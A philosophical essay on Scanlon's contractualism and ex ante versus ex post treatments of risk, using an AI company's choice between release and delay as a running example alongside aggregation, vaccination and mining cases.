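# Ex ante contractualism and the justification of catastrophic risk: investors' returns against the public's exposure

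## How contractualism judges a company that puts the public at risk

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in a 1982 essay and then at length in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its central idea is that people should act only in ways they can justify to each person they affect. More exactly, an act is wrong if, for every principle that would permit it, someone could reasonably reject that principle.

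Philosophers have mostly applied contractualism to rescues, promises and vaccines. The same reasoning applies to a company that has built a powerful AI system and must either release it now or hold it back. Release carries some chance of a deadly catastrophe, while delay costs the company's investors money. An *exposed person* is anyone whose life the company's AI development puts at risk, including people who own shares or benefit from the product. The contractualist question is whether the company can justify release to each exposed person individually. Scanlon did not devise the theory with AI companies in mind, so the verdicts below are inferences from its premises.

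A contractualist verdict covers only part of morality. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, describes contractualism as an account of what people owe to each other and accepts that some moral faults, such as neglecting one's own talents, fall outside it. A company could pass the contractualist test and still deserve criticism on other grounds, such as damage to the natural environment.

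The test also does not depend on what people actually agree to. As Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism*, some people think so little of their own interests that they would accept being treated badly, and if their acceptance settled the matter, treating them badly would be right. Similarly, public indifference to the chance of catastrophe would not make a product's release permissible, nor would public panic make it wrong to release a harmless one.

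### The test, step by step

The reasoning starts with candidate principles. Suikkanen uses a simple pair of rules, one permitting a kind of act and one forbidding it, but warns that real moral principles have conditions, exceptions and a certain weight when they conflict. For the company, one candidate would let developers release any system they expect to be profitable. Another would require them to hold back a system that carries a real chance of catastrophe until they have reduced that chance. Many principles fall between these two, such as one permitting release after outside testing.

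Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, argues for judging the principle behind a release and not just the release itself, because people have reason to care about more than the effects of single acts. Small harms from many agents can add up for one person, as with pollution, where each act may shorten a life by less than a minute. Duties can add up for an agent too. People also want what John Stuart Mill called security, a justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways. A principle permitting profitable releases would apply to every developer, and nobody living under it could be confident that strangers were not risking her life. Investors have their own reason to want security, since they would like to fund a lawful business without wondering whether someone will halt it.

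Scanlon now thinks that in most cases of accumulating harm, what is wrong depends on social norms. If people already accept a norm against the harm, an act is wrong because it breaks that norm, since the effect of one act is usually trivial. If a norm is needed but doesn't exist yet, quietly doing the right thing is not enough, and each agent must make some effort to establish the norm. On this view, a developer working without any accepted limit on dangerous releases would owe it to the public not only to be cautious but also to say openly that a limit is needed and that it is willing to comply.

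The next step is to imagine each principle in general use and ask how people's lives would go under it. A *complaint* is one person's objection to a principle, based on how the principle would burden that person. Complaints rest on what Scanlon calls *generic reasons*, the reasons people have because of their situation, whatever their particular tastes. Scanlon's 1998 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, relies on "commonly available information about what people have reason to want" to identify them. People have generic reasons to want to avoid bodily harm and to be able to rely on other people's assurances. The company therefore does not need to interview anybody. An investor who craved the money for a private obsession would have no stronger complaint than another investor with the same sum at stake, and an exposed person who enjoyed danger would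 have no weaker complaint than her neighbours.

Nobody may reject a principle for permitting wrong acts, because the theory is meant to explain wrongness. For the same reason, the company cannot simply reply that it has a right to sell its product. Scanlon thinks an appeal to a right needs a further account of what the right is and why it matters, and comparing reasons is supposed to supply that account.

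Reasons must also be *personal*, meaning that they concern what living under the principle would do to the person who objects. Impersonal reasons, such as the overall value of an outcome, do not count. In the argument about AI, the company's defenders therefore cannot cite the size of the economy or the advance of knowledge as goods in themselves, and its critics cannot cite the badness of a universe without human beings. Each side has to find a person whose life would be made worse by a principle it opposes, which is often possible. For example, a patient waiting for a treatment that the system would help to discover has a good personal reason to favour release.

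Personal reasons for rejecting a principle extend beyond well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it. A principle that let only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass would give everyone else a reason to object, even if the only alternative were that nobody walked on it. Likewise, a person exposed to a company's risk might object to the danger and, separately, to a principle that leaves her safety to the company's discretion.

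A person can reasonably reject a principle only if she has sufficient reason to do so after taking account of other people's reasons, so having a complaint is not enough. In his 1982 essay, Scanlon held that it would be unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you when every alternative would burden others much more. In practice, one compares principles in pairs, finds the strongest complaint any one person has against each, and discards the principle that faces the stronger complaint.

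Suppose, for simplicity, that release would certainly kill one exposed person and that delay would cost each investor some profit. The exposed person loses her life under the permissive principle, while the worst-placed investor loses money under the restrictive one. She can therefore reasonably reject the permissive principle, but the investor cannot reasonably reject the restrictive one, so release is wrong.

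### Why the investors cannot add up their losses

The view Scanlon held in 1998 rules out *aggregation*, which means adding up different people's benefits or burdens so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. The company therefore cannot defend itself by citing the enormous combined loss of its many investors. On this view, complaints belong to individuals, and no individual suffers the combined loss.

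Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the ban with the case Death versus Headaches. A rescuer can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare other people a mild headache each. Ann's complaint at being left to die is far stronger than anyone's complaint about a headache, so the rescuer must save Ann, however many headaches that leaves. A utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total well-being, has to say that the rescuer should let Ann die if doing so would prevent enough headaches.

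In Scanlon's own example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on the arm of Jones, a worker there, and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means shutting off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if the station waits. Scanlon concludes that the station should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as his pain.

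In the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted that the case captures any commonly held conviction. A reader commented under the post that rescue spares Jones a harm, whereas the viewers only miss out on a benefit, and that this difference may explain the reaction without any ban on adding. Exposed people and investors differ in the same way, so someone who rejects the ban could still think that the public's complaint deserves extra weight. Death versus Headaches is a cleaner test of the ban because headaches are harms too.

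The ban rests on what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. One person may sensibly accept pain today for a larger benefit next year, because the same person bears the pain and enjoys the benefit. But when one person dies and a million others each receive a little money, the person who bears the loss gets none of the benefit. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a population as though it were one large person who could make such trades. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes the motive as the idea that morality should protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good.

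A hypothetical example shows how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a million investors would each lose $1,000 if the company delayed a release, and the release would certainly kill one person. Cost-benefit analysts who value a life at $10 million would recommend release, because the investors would lose $1 billion in total. They would still recommend it if it killed ninety-nine people. With only 5,000 investors and one death, the investors' total loss would be $5 million, and the analysts would recommend delay. A contractualist would compare one investor's $1,000 loss with one person's death in all these cases, however many investors there are.

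The ban has awkward results in other cases. One example, drawn from Parfit's writing, is a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. If only the strongest single complaint matters, the million must suffer. Some contractualists accept this. Others treat such close complaints as equal in strength and then let numbers decide. A related position, limited aggregation, lets smaller claims add up only if each is close enough in strength to the largest opposing claim. None of these positions helps the investors in the example much, since losing $1,000 is nowhere near as bad as losing one's life.

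### Equal complaints and Scanlon's second thoughts

Even in 1998, Scanlon let the number of people affected matter, but only to break ties between equally strong complaints. Suppose the tide is about to drown five swimmers on one rock and one swimmer on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint at being left to drown, so comparing them in pairs yields a tie. Scanlon argued that the lifeguard must save the five rather than toss a coin. The lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and each of the other four could then object that a principle allowing the lifeguard to save the one treats her presence as making no difference.

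The rule could matter to an AI company if lives were at stake on both sides, for example because its system would cure a fatal disease. A patient's death and an exposed person's death are equal losses, so the number of people on each side would count. Lost returns alone do not create such a tie.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that the protest tacitly relies on the group's combined claims. Each of the five has a reason to want to live, but the lone swimmer's reason is just as strong, and "my presence makes no difference" is not a further burden on anyone's life. Scanlon now concedes the point. He also says he was wrong to bar aggregation altogether by weighing each person's reason against only the strongest reason on the other side. Moral principles are supposed to take everyone's reasons into account, and comparing them strictly one against one leaves most of them out.

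He instead asks whether one of the five can reasonably reject a principle that permits saving the lone swimmer. Her reason to live is as strong as the swimmer's. If she rejects the principle, the swimmer drowns, which counts against rejecting it. But the other four are rescued along with her, and the reason of any one of them counterbalances the swimmer's. Her own reason is then unopposed, so she can reasonably reject the principle. She still objects only on her own behalf, since the rescue of the other four offsets the swimmer's death without making her complaint any stronger.

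The argument covers only equal stakes. Extending it to unequal ones would require saying how many lesser burdens counterbalance a greater one, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account. The revision is also asymmetric, since many small losses can never combine into a ground for rejecting a principle, because no single person suffers them all, yet they may count against another person's rejection. The investors could not pool their losses to reject a rule requiring delay, but an exposed person might still have to consider those losses before rejecting a rule permitting release. The company could then cite them in defence of release, which the 1998 view did not allow.

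The width of this opening depends on which reasons are relevant to the decision, and Scanlon has revised his transmitter room example on this point. The station has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken their money for it, so their reasons include that assurance as well as their enjoyment. Jones's pain is clearly sufficient reason to break the assurance, so the station's obligation to broadcast lapses and there is nothing left to add up across viewers. The size of the audience would still matter when the station schedules routine maintenance.

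Investors are much like paying viewers, in that they put in money expecting returns. If the danger to an exposed person is reason enough to disappoint that expectation, the number of investors disappointed doesn't matter. If the danger is too slight for that, their returns must still be weighed against it.

But Jones is certainly in pain, whereas an exposed person faces a catastrophe that may never happen. *Ex ante* contractualists measure a person's complaint about such a risk by their prospects before the act, discounting the harm by its improbability. *Ex post* contractualists measure it by the harms people would suffer in the outcomes the act may produce.

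## Why risk is hard for contractualism: Scanlon's account and Fried's challenge

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon measured complaints about risk by the harm itself. If a principle lets airlines fly over people's homes, then given enough flights, wreckage will eventually kill someone on the ground, and that person can object that the principle leads to her death. Scanlon gave this objection its full weight even though crashes are rare and nobody could have known beforehand whom the wreckage would hit. Suikkanen therefore classes the 1998 theory as ex post.

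Scanlon still used improbability to judge how much care people owe each other. He thought that going ahead with conduct that is sure to injure somebody almost conclusively shows too little care. When conduct only might injure somebody, the agent may go ahead after taking reasonable precautions, and does no wrong even if an accident follows. Scanlon rejected any stricter standard as "too confining", because it would end flying, driving and the construction of tall buildings.

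In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), the legal scholar Fried compares two of Scanlon's cases. The television station must rescue the injured Jones at once, yet it may build new transmission towers to improve its viewers' reception, even though some workers on such a project will probably suffer injuries as bad as his. Scanlon explained the difference by saying that the builders merely fail to prevent accidents, whereas the station would be withholding help from someone who needs it. Fried replies that the builders also foresee injuries and just don't know which worker will get hurt, or when.

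Scanlon also held that precautions should not vary with the size of the benefit, so workers on a house for one family deserve the same protection as workers on an apartment block or a public bridge. On this view, a company would be wrong to test an AI system less thoroughly just because more people stood to profit from it. The principle does not determine how much testing is enough, and Scanlon gave no formula for that.

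A deeper difficulty is that if the crash victim's complaint keeps its full weight, it should outweigh that of any single passenger, who would lose only convenient travel under a ban on flying. The objection that such a ban is too confining rests on those same losses, none of which comes close to the loss of a life.

### Ashford's objection

In a passage from *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* quoted in Morgan-Knapp's *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (2015), Ashford (2003) applies this comparison to the many ordinary activities that create a remote risk of death for people who can expect no benefit from them. Giving up those activities would make life much poorer, but as long as people's lives remained well worth living, each of them would lose less than someone who is killed. Contractualists would therefore have to support measures that slightly lowered a few people's tiny risk,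 even if those measures "severely impoverished the lives of millions".

Utilitarians avoid this result by adding up the losses of the millions. Ashford concludes that a plausible utilitarianism would ask much less of people in a better world, while contractualism would stay extremely demanding in any world people could realistically bring about.

Some remote risks escape the objection. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex post contractualists need only worry about foreseeable harm, and that harm becomes foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a chance of about 1/*n* of suffering it. Endörfer treats this as near certainty that someone will be harmed, but that overstates the probability. If the risks are independent, there is still a 37 per cent chance that nobody is harmed. The paper's main example meets both standards. Ten million people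 live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from debris. The expected number of injuries is ten, and the chance that everyone escapes is about one in 22,000. A single drive to the shops may therefore fall below the threshold, but aviation and road traffic as general practices do not.

Scanlon has since answered the charge that his theory demands too much, though he was discussing duties of aid rather than risk. Suppose a principle entitled people to someone else's organ whenever they would gain more years of life from it than the owner would lose. Everyone would be both a possible donor and a possible recipient, and a recipient could keep the organ only until someone else would benefit more from it. The entitlement would therefore be less valuable than it seems, and people would have less reason to insist on it.

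This reply does not carry over easily to flying. A ban would save the life of the person under the flight path, and no later claimant could take that benefit away from her. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, makes a similar point about ex post contractualism generally, arguing that the burdens of living under strict rules count against those rules but cannot outweigh somebody's premature death.

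### Fried's argument

Fried turns the difficulty into a general argument against contractualism as an alternative to aggregation. She leaves crime aside, since nobody needs to protect a criminal's interest in committing it, and considers useful conduct that may injure someone. She wants to know whether contractualists have a rule for such conduct that would lead to different decisions from adding up costs and benefits. Whether they might have a better explanation for the same decisions is a matter she deliberately sets aside. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

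1. Almost all harm to others comes from conduct that is only risky when people choose it.
2. A ban on imposing serious harm, if it covered such conduct, would rule out nearly all action.
3. Any workable rule must therefore trade people's freedom to act against the harm that others can expect.
4. That trade lets small benefits to many people justify a grave risk to one.

If this is right, contractualists must either forbid almost everything or accept the trade-offs between people that their theory was meant to rule out.

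Philosophers' examples usually fix the outcome in advance, which hides how rarely anyone knows that an act will do harm, since even a loaded gun can misfire. Whether harm looks certain also depends on whether we consider each person separately or everyone together. If a vaccine kills one recipient in a million and ten million people receive it, each person's risk is minute, but we should expect ten deaths. Fried argues that whether the vaccination campaign is permissible cannot depend on which of these two descriptions of it we use.

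Many contractualists keep a separate rule for harms they regard as certain. Fried illustrates this with two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulance speed if speeding saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But the town may not commit the driver in advance to run over a pedestrian whenever braking would cost five patients their lives, because by then the pedestrian no longer has any interest in taking the risk. Fried thinks both cases involve the same bargain, considered at different times, and that contractualists need an argument for judging it at the later time. Even with such an argument, their rule would cover only a few strange emergencies, and cost-benefit analysis would still govern roads, factories and hospitals.

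A ban covering uncertain harms as well would lead to what John Broome called moral gridlock. Nearly any act may turn out to have a victim, and if that victim could veto it, hardly anyone could do anything. One could object to a total ban because it would also kill people, by stopping ambulances and food deliveries. There would then be deaths on both sides, and under Scanlon's 1998 rule for equal complaints, the choice would depend on how many people die on each side. Fried observes that if we ignore probabilities, the worst possible outcome of almost any choice is somebody's death. Almost every case would then be a tie, and Scanlon's rule would bring back aggregation.

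So people need a rule that allows some danger. Most of us want to pursue our own projects and also to be safe from other people's, and we can't have both in full. Fried uses a sports stadium to show what a compromise involves. A city expects 100,000 spectators a year, each of whom values the entertainment at $100, so the stadium is worth $10 million a year to them. Construction endangers passers-by, but the city can reduce deaths by spending more on safety. The last column below adds a value of $10 million per life, as in the earlier example of delayed release.

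| Spending on safety | Expected deaths | Spending plus value of lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4 | $41 million |
| $10 million | 2 | $30 million |
| $50 billion | 1 | $50.01 billion |

Cost-benefit analysts would choose the middle row, and three years of entertainment would cover that cost. Contractualists who judged by outcomes could not allow the stadium, since someone dies even at the highest level of spending. Those who required every precaution that saves a life would demand $50 billion, and nobody would build the stadium. Contractualists who settle for $10 million because more would be unreasonable have to explain how they reached that figure without weighing money against lives.

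Scanlon's fixed standard of care separates him less clearly from cost-benefit analysts than he supposed. Once they have established that a project is worth doing, they too ignore the size of its benefits when they set precautions, and compare only the cost of extra safety with the harm it prevents.

The premise about small benefits to many people is the most open to doubt. Fried supports it by imagining people who choose principles before they know how they will fare. Each prefers the principle with the best expected result for her, which will be roughly the one with the best total result if risks and benefits fall evenly on everyone. Fried acknowledges that her argument depends on this condition. She thinks the only clearly workable alternative to ordinary aggregation that contractualists have found is rules that protect people with worse prospects, but that these rules would apply to few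 real cases.

In her 2020 book *Facing Up to Scarcity*, Fried extended the criticism from contractualism to nonconsequentialist moral and political thought more broadly. She argues that these theories do not adequately address the trade-offs that scarcity forces on people.

### James on good and bad aggregation

James agrees that contractualists who judge by outcomes will struggle to justify most public policy, so he measures complaints by people's prospects instead. Johann Frick does the same in more detail, and Scanlon has since suggested that he perhaps should have done so too. This approach risks turning contractualism into cost-benefit analysis under another name, as Fried fears.

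James answers by separating the way officials make a decision from the principle that authorises them to make it that way. Suppose a highways agency ranks road repairs by total benefit per dollar, which involves adding up benefits across people. Each road user might still be able to accept a principle that allows this, because over the years it makes her own journeys safer and cheaper. James thinks this kind of aggregation is unavoidable and proper in public life. It becomes objectionable if officials rely on the total when someone has a reasonable complaint about the risks they impose on her, so general benefit alone is not enough to justify the method.

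The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody in society would choose whatever gave the highest average well-being. James denies that contractualism leads to this conclusion, and cites Broome's criticism that Harsanyi assumes something about morality without defending it. He also considers a compulsory lottery for medical experiments that would save millions of lives. A low chance of being picked does not settle whether the lottery is permissible, because that also depends on how much weight people's control over their own bodies has, and whether it rules out arguments from low odds altogether.

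James also responds to Fried's complaint that identical risks should receive identical treatment. A driver on one trip to the store may reasonably ignore a minute chance of killing someone, while a regulator who can see thousands of such trips may have to act, because the two differ in what they can know and manage. By the same reasoning, a regulator overseeing many AI releases could owe the public precautions that no single release seems to require.

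This leaves room for judgement, and a critic could say that cost-benefit analysis at least gives definite answers. James calls that largely an illusion, because a decision rule needs a moral justification, and without one its answers are no better than a coin toss.

His reply accepts that useful conduct is risky, that strict bans would paralyse us and that people must compromise. But he denies that the compromise must rest on adding up small benefits to many people, because each person can judge it by her own prospects. This is a good defence of the theory's reasoning, but it does less to meet Fried's challenge, because she asked for different decisions. The highways agency will repair the same roads in the same order whether utilitarians or contractualists justify its decisions. To meet the challenge, contractualists need cases in which someone's complaint changes the decision.

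### Precaution for people who expect to lose

Morgan-Knapp looks for such cases in environmental regulation. In 1981 Ronald Reagan directed US federal agencies by executive order to maximise net benefits to society, and Bill Clinton and Barack Obama reaffirmed the approach. Defenders of the precautionary principle believe that regulators should be more cautious, and Morgan-Knapp thinks contractualism can show why.

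He begins by conceding that contractualists and cost-benefit analysts reach the same verdict when everyone faces the same risk and can expect to gain more than she loses. Suppose an agency allows a level of pollution that gives each of a million people a one-in-500,000 chance of fatal cancer, so that it expects two deaths. If each of them can expect to gain more than she loses, nobody can reasonably object beforehand.

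Morgan-Knapp proposes that governments permit risky activities only in forms that leave nobody with a negative expected value. This standard differs from cost-benefit analysis when some people can expect to lose. With hydraulic fracturing for gas, one household may earn money from drilling rights while another gets only the danger of polluted water. A gas company can make leaks less likely by spending more on a well's casing. Cost-benefit analysts would weigh the savings from a cheaper casing against the extra danger. Under Morgan-Knapp's standard, savings for the company, its investors and its customers cannot justify extra danger to a neighbour who receives none of them.

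Fried had anticipated such a veto. Her example is a toxic waste dump that a government wants to place near a poor town because it will lower land values less there than elsewhere. She has some sympathy for a veto in such cases, but thinks that giving one to every group with worse prospects would soon bring gridlock back. The Amish, who gain next to nothing from air travel, could veto all flights. Judging transport as a whole would not help, since they also gain little from other modern transport. Morgan-Knapp replies that regulators can demand better safety measures instead of banning an activity. Where some danger remains, they can make those who profit share enough of the benefit to leave the others no worse off in expectation.

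It is less clear that contractualism requires such a strict standard, since having a complaint alone is not enough to reject a principle. Endörfer therefore reads ex ante contractualism as permitting air travel even when planes fly over people who gain nothing from it, because a remote risk of injury is a lighter burden than losing the ability to fly. Giving a veto to everyone with an expected loss, however small, goes beyond comparing complaints and needs a separate argument.

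Even without the veto, comparing one person's prospects with another's can lead to different decisions from adding them up. Imagine a factory that exposes each of a million neighbours to a one-in-a-million chance of death. At $10 million per life, each neighbour bears an expected burden of $10, and together they bear $10 million. Money is only a rough stand-in for the strength of a complaint, but it makes the comparison easy to follow:

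- If cheaper production saves fifty million distant customers $1 each, the total saving is $50 million and cost-benefit analysts approve. A neighbour's $10 burden outweighs any one customer's $1, so ex ante contractualists object.
- If it saves only ten thousand customers $100 each, the total saving is $1 million and cost-benefit analysts object. One customer's $100 outweighs a neighbour's $10, so contractualists who merely compare individual prospects would approve.

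The example with fifty million customers shows that contractualists can discount for probability without letting small benefits to many justify the risk, which is an exception to Fried's last premise. Defenders of precaution will like the example with ten thousand customers less, because it shows that ignoring numbers can make contractualists more permissive than the analysts. Morgan-Knapp's stricter standard would block that result. This is one reason to want the standard, but not yet a contractualist argument for it.

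Fried's dilemma therefore still holds in part. It counts against contractualists who give the eventual victim's death its full weight and add nothing to soften the result. When everyone shares the risks and benefits equally, contractualists who judge by prospects follow the same rule as cost-benefit analysts, though for different reasons. When the danger falls on some people and the profit goes to others, the rules differ, and the remaining dispute is over how common such cases are. Fried thinks most accidental harm comes from risks that people share roughly equally, while Morgan-Knapp thinks many risky activities have predictable losers, and both rely on examples rather than counts of cases.

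An AI company deciding whether to pay for another round of safety tests could easily face people on both sides of that line. On Morgan-Knapp's standard, the company cannot use investors' savings to justify skipping the tests to an exposed person who expects little from the product. On a plain comparison of prospects, the savings do count, but only one investor's share of them.

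## Judging risks by each person's prospects: Frick's argument

The philosopher Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, gave the fullest defence of judging complaints by prospects. When an act carries a single danger, the rule comes down to one multiplication:

strength of a person's complaint = severity of the harm for her × probability that she suffers it

Suppose a system has one chance in 10,000 of killing a particular woman. On a scale where a life in full health is worth 10 and death 0, she stands to lose 10, so her complaint has a strength of 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.001. If the system might harm her in several ways, the strength of her complaint is the sum of each harm multiplied by its likelihood, as Suikkanen explains. This does not break the ban on aggregation, because the sum includes only harms that might happen to her.

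A person's complaint also depends on what else the company could do. If one option gives her an expected well-being of 9 and another gives her 7, she has a complaint of 2 against the second and none against the first. Ex ante contractualists then compare the strongest complaint against each option in the usual way. Imposing even a slight risk can therefore be wrong if a safer option would bring much the same benefit, a point Endörfer takes from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai. A company that could make a release ten times safer at almost no cost to any investor could not defend the more dangerous version by saying the danger was small.

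Philosophers disagree about which kind of probability belongs in the formula. *Epistemic probability* reflects what the evidence supports, while *objective probability* reflects chance in the world. If someone has tossed a coin and covered it, the epistemic probability of heads is still a half, but the objective probability is now either zero or one. Frick discounts by epistemic probability. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a version that discounts by objective risk instead. The choice could matter a great deal to an AI company, because a finished system may be like the covered coin, already dangerous or safe without anyone knowing which. Rüger also favors epistemic probability and doubts that objective chances exist.

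### One million children

In Frick's example Mass Vaccination, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one vaccine. Frick compares Vaccine 1 with each of the others in separate cases, and Rüger sets out all three together:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that it does nothing for her, in which case she dies. One child's result has no bearing on another's.
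- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, because of a peculiarity in their genes. We already know which children these are.

The expected number of deaths is 1,000 under Vaccine 2, while exactly 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 3. The children who die under Vaccine 3 are *identified victims*, whom we can name beforehand. Those who die under Vaccine 2 are *statistical victims*, whom nobody can yet pick out. Frick thinks this distinction matters a great deal.

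Rüger supposes that life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on the ten-point scale. Vaccine 1 then gives every child 8, Vaccine 2 gives every child 9.99 (0.999 × 10), and Vaccine 3 gives most children 10 and the doomed children 0. On those figures, the strongest complaints in each pair are as follows.

| Choice | Strongest complaint against the first | Strongest complaint against the second | Ex ante verdict |
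|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or Vaccine 2 | 1.99, from every child | None | Vaccine 2 |
| Vaccine 1 or Vaccine 3 | 2, from each child whom Vaccine 3 would protect | 8, from each doomed child | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3 | 0.01, from each child whom Vaccine 3 would protect | 9.99, from each doomed child | Vaccine 2 |

In the second row, a doomed child's complaint against Vaccine 3 is 8 because Vaccine 1 would have left her with a paralysed leg, so the life she loses would not have been in full health. Rüger thinks Frick overlooked this detail, though it does not change the verdict.

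Frick's ranking differs from those of both main rival views. Vaccines 2 and 3 produce the same expected total well-being, 9.99 million against 8 million for Vaccine 1, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them and prefers either to Vaccine 1. An ex post contractualist also treats them alike but prefers Vaccine 1 to both, because among a million children at least one will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that death is worse than any child's paralysis. Frick accepts the deaths under Vaccine 2 but not those under Vaccine 3. The choice between Vaccines 1 and 3 is therefore the kind of case Fried asked for, in which contractualists who discount for probability decide differently from people who add up harms and benefits.

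Rüger's figure of 8 is arbitrary, but Vaccine 2 has a higher expected value than Vaccine 1 as long as life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99. At a value of 8, however, even a vaccine with a 19 per cent chance of failure would beat Vaccine 1, by 8.1 to 8, and we should expect 190,000 children to die. Few parents would take that gamble for their own child. Either 8 is much too low, or people are right to be warier of death than a simple expected value calculation implies. Anyone who uses the formula to defend a risky release therefore has to defend the values in it as well as the probabilities.

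### The argument from a single child

Frick's reason for discounting starts from a case with only one patient. Suppose we are choosing a vaccine for Ann and care only about her good. Vaccine 2 offers her 9.99 and Vaccine 1 offers 8, so we choose Vaccine 2. If it fails and she dies, we were unlucky but did not treat her badly. In Suikkanen's version, a child called Clara chooses for herself, and she too would have no ground for complaint if her choice went wrong.

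The other 999,999 children each face the same odds and stakes as Ann, so Vaccine 2 is the better choice for each of them for the same reason. Mass Vaccination is a million of these single-child gambles. If we choose Vaccine 2, then whatever happens, we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child on the evidence we had, which we could not tell any of them if we chose Vaccine 1.

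From this Frick derives the *ex ante Pareto principle*, that we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected benefit than any other option would. The principle seems to suit contractualists well because it requires better prospects for every person, not just a favourable total, and each person can check this by looking at her own case. Rüger ultimately rejects the principle but calls the argument for it "very seductive".

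An ex post contractualist will answer that a million gambles differ from one. Ann will probably live, but when a million children take the same vaccine, at least one will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint should get full weight. Frick replies that the near-certainty of a death somewhere in the crowd does not burden any particular child. Treating other children does not worsen Ann's prospects. It would be odd if a child who died in the mass case had a complaint that Clara would lack after the same gamble with the same result. The reply is persuasive against the idea that other people's gambles strengthen one person's complaint, but it does not settle whether a victim who already exists should get less protection because nobody knows who she is.

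A gamble can also be good for someone without others being permitted to make it on her behalf. In an essay for Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), a collection about his work, Scanlon considers a scheme in which people draw lots and the losers give up vital organs. Joining might raise a person's life expectancy enough to give her good reason to sign up, but it does not follow that morality could require a donation from someone who never agreed to it. Scanlon credits Frick with the same point, and Frick guards against such schemes by requiring people to be able to justify each stage of a policy when they carry it out.

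Mass Vaccination avoids much of this difficulty because the threat to the children comes from the virus, and any vaccine improves their chances. A company that releases a dangerous system creates a threat people would not otherwise face. The ex ante Pareto principle, as Frick states it, does not distinguish between these cases. Someone who thinks imposing a danger is worse than failing to remove one could therefore accept the verdict about vaccines and still want more than a good expected value before a company exposes people to a new risk.

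Decision-makers also cannot improve their position by remaining ignorant. Frick imagines a very expensive test that would reveal which children a vaccine cannot help. He thinks we may vaccinate without it, because we can tell each child that the vaccine is very likely to benefit her, given justifiable limits on what we can spend to learn more about her case. If the test were cheap, we could not honestly say this. By the same reasoning, a company that skipped an affordable safety evaluation could not cite its own uncertainty as a reason for discounting people's complaints.

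### Counting numbers through each person's odds

The subtitle of Frick's paper is *How to count the numbers without aggregating*. The number of people affected can matter because it changes the odds each person faces. Suikkanen mentions choices between saving one person from death and saving many from a lesser injury, such as blindness or paralysis. An ex post contractualist seems bound to save the one, however many others there are. But suppose people choose a policy before anyone knows who will be in which position, and each person is equally likely to be in any of them.

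The value of life with a paralysed leg is still 8. If one person will face death and four will face paralysis, a policy of saving the one gives each of the five an expected well-being of 8.4, and a policy of saving the four gives each of them 8. Everyone should prefer to save the one. If six people will face paralysis, saving the one gives each of the seven about 8.3 and saving the six gives each about 8.6, so the preference reverses. The larger group matters because each person is now more likely to belong to it, not because different people's losses are added together.

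A utilitarian would reach the same result, since under equal odds each person's expected well-being is the total divided by the number of people. Rüger therefore suspects that Frick has brought aggregation back in another form, because the number of people changes the decision even though it makes nobody's injury worse. Frick has to reply that his justification differs from the utilitarian's. He can address it to each person in terms of her own prospects, and it no longer applies once people's prospects differ. In the choice between Vaccines 1 and 3, 999,000 children do better with Vaccine 3, but their number does not strengthen their case against that of a single doomed child.

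Frick's work also changed Scanlon's mind. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) returned to the question of risk because of an example that Alex Voorhoeve had raised against his account of responsibility. Scanlon decided that the problem was how contractualism handles risk, and argued that it should *sometimes* measure a risk of harm ex ante. Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's paper. Suikkanen fairly lists Scanlon among the defenders of ex ante contractualism, though Scanlon endorses the ex ante approach only for some cases.

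### When people's prospects conflict

The argument from the single child works only when the same option is best for everyone. A choice is *competitive ex ante* when no single option gives everyone their best prospects, so people's interests conflict before anyone knows the outcome. Vaccine 3 makes the choice competitive because the doomed children know from the start that it will not help them.

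Frick's example Miners is a harder case of this kind. A miner, also called Jones, is trapped in a shaft and will die unless we rescue him. The rescue would use money that could instead make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will work there, cutting each person's risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two lives on average, whereas the rescue would save one.

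Frick argues that we should rescue Jones. He first compares two people's claims. If we could either save one person from certain death or cut Bob's risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, we should plainly save the first person. Each of the 100 workers has the same claim as Bob, so none has a claim as strong as Jones's. On the ten-point scale, Jones's claim is worth 10 and each worker's is worth 0.2. Contractualists may not add the workers' claims together, so Jones's claim prevails.

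According to Frick, ex post contractualists have to abandon Jones, because they expect two later deaths, each as bad as his, and side with the larger number when complaints are equally strong. He thinks they reach this result through hidden aggregation. Bob dies in one possible future, and a different worker dies in another. Ex post contractualists can construct a victim with a full-strength complaint only by combining these futures, since each actual worker's risk of death has risen by just two percentage points.

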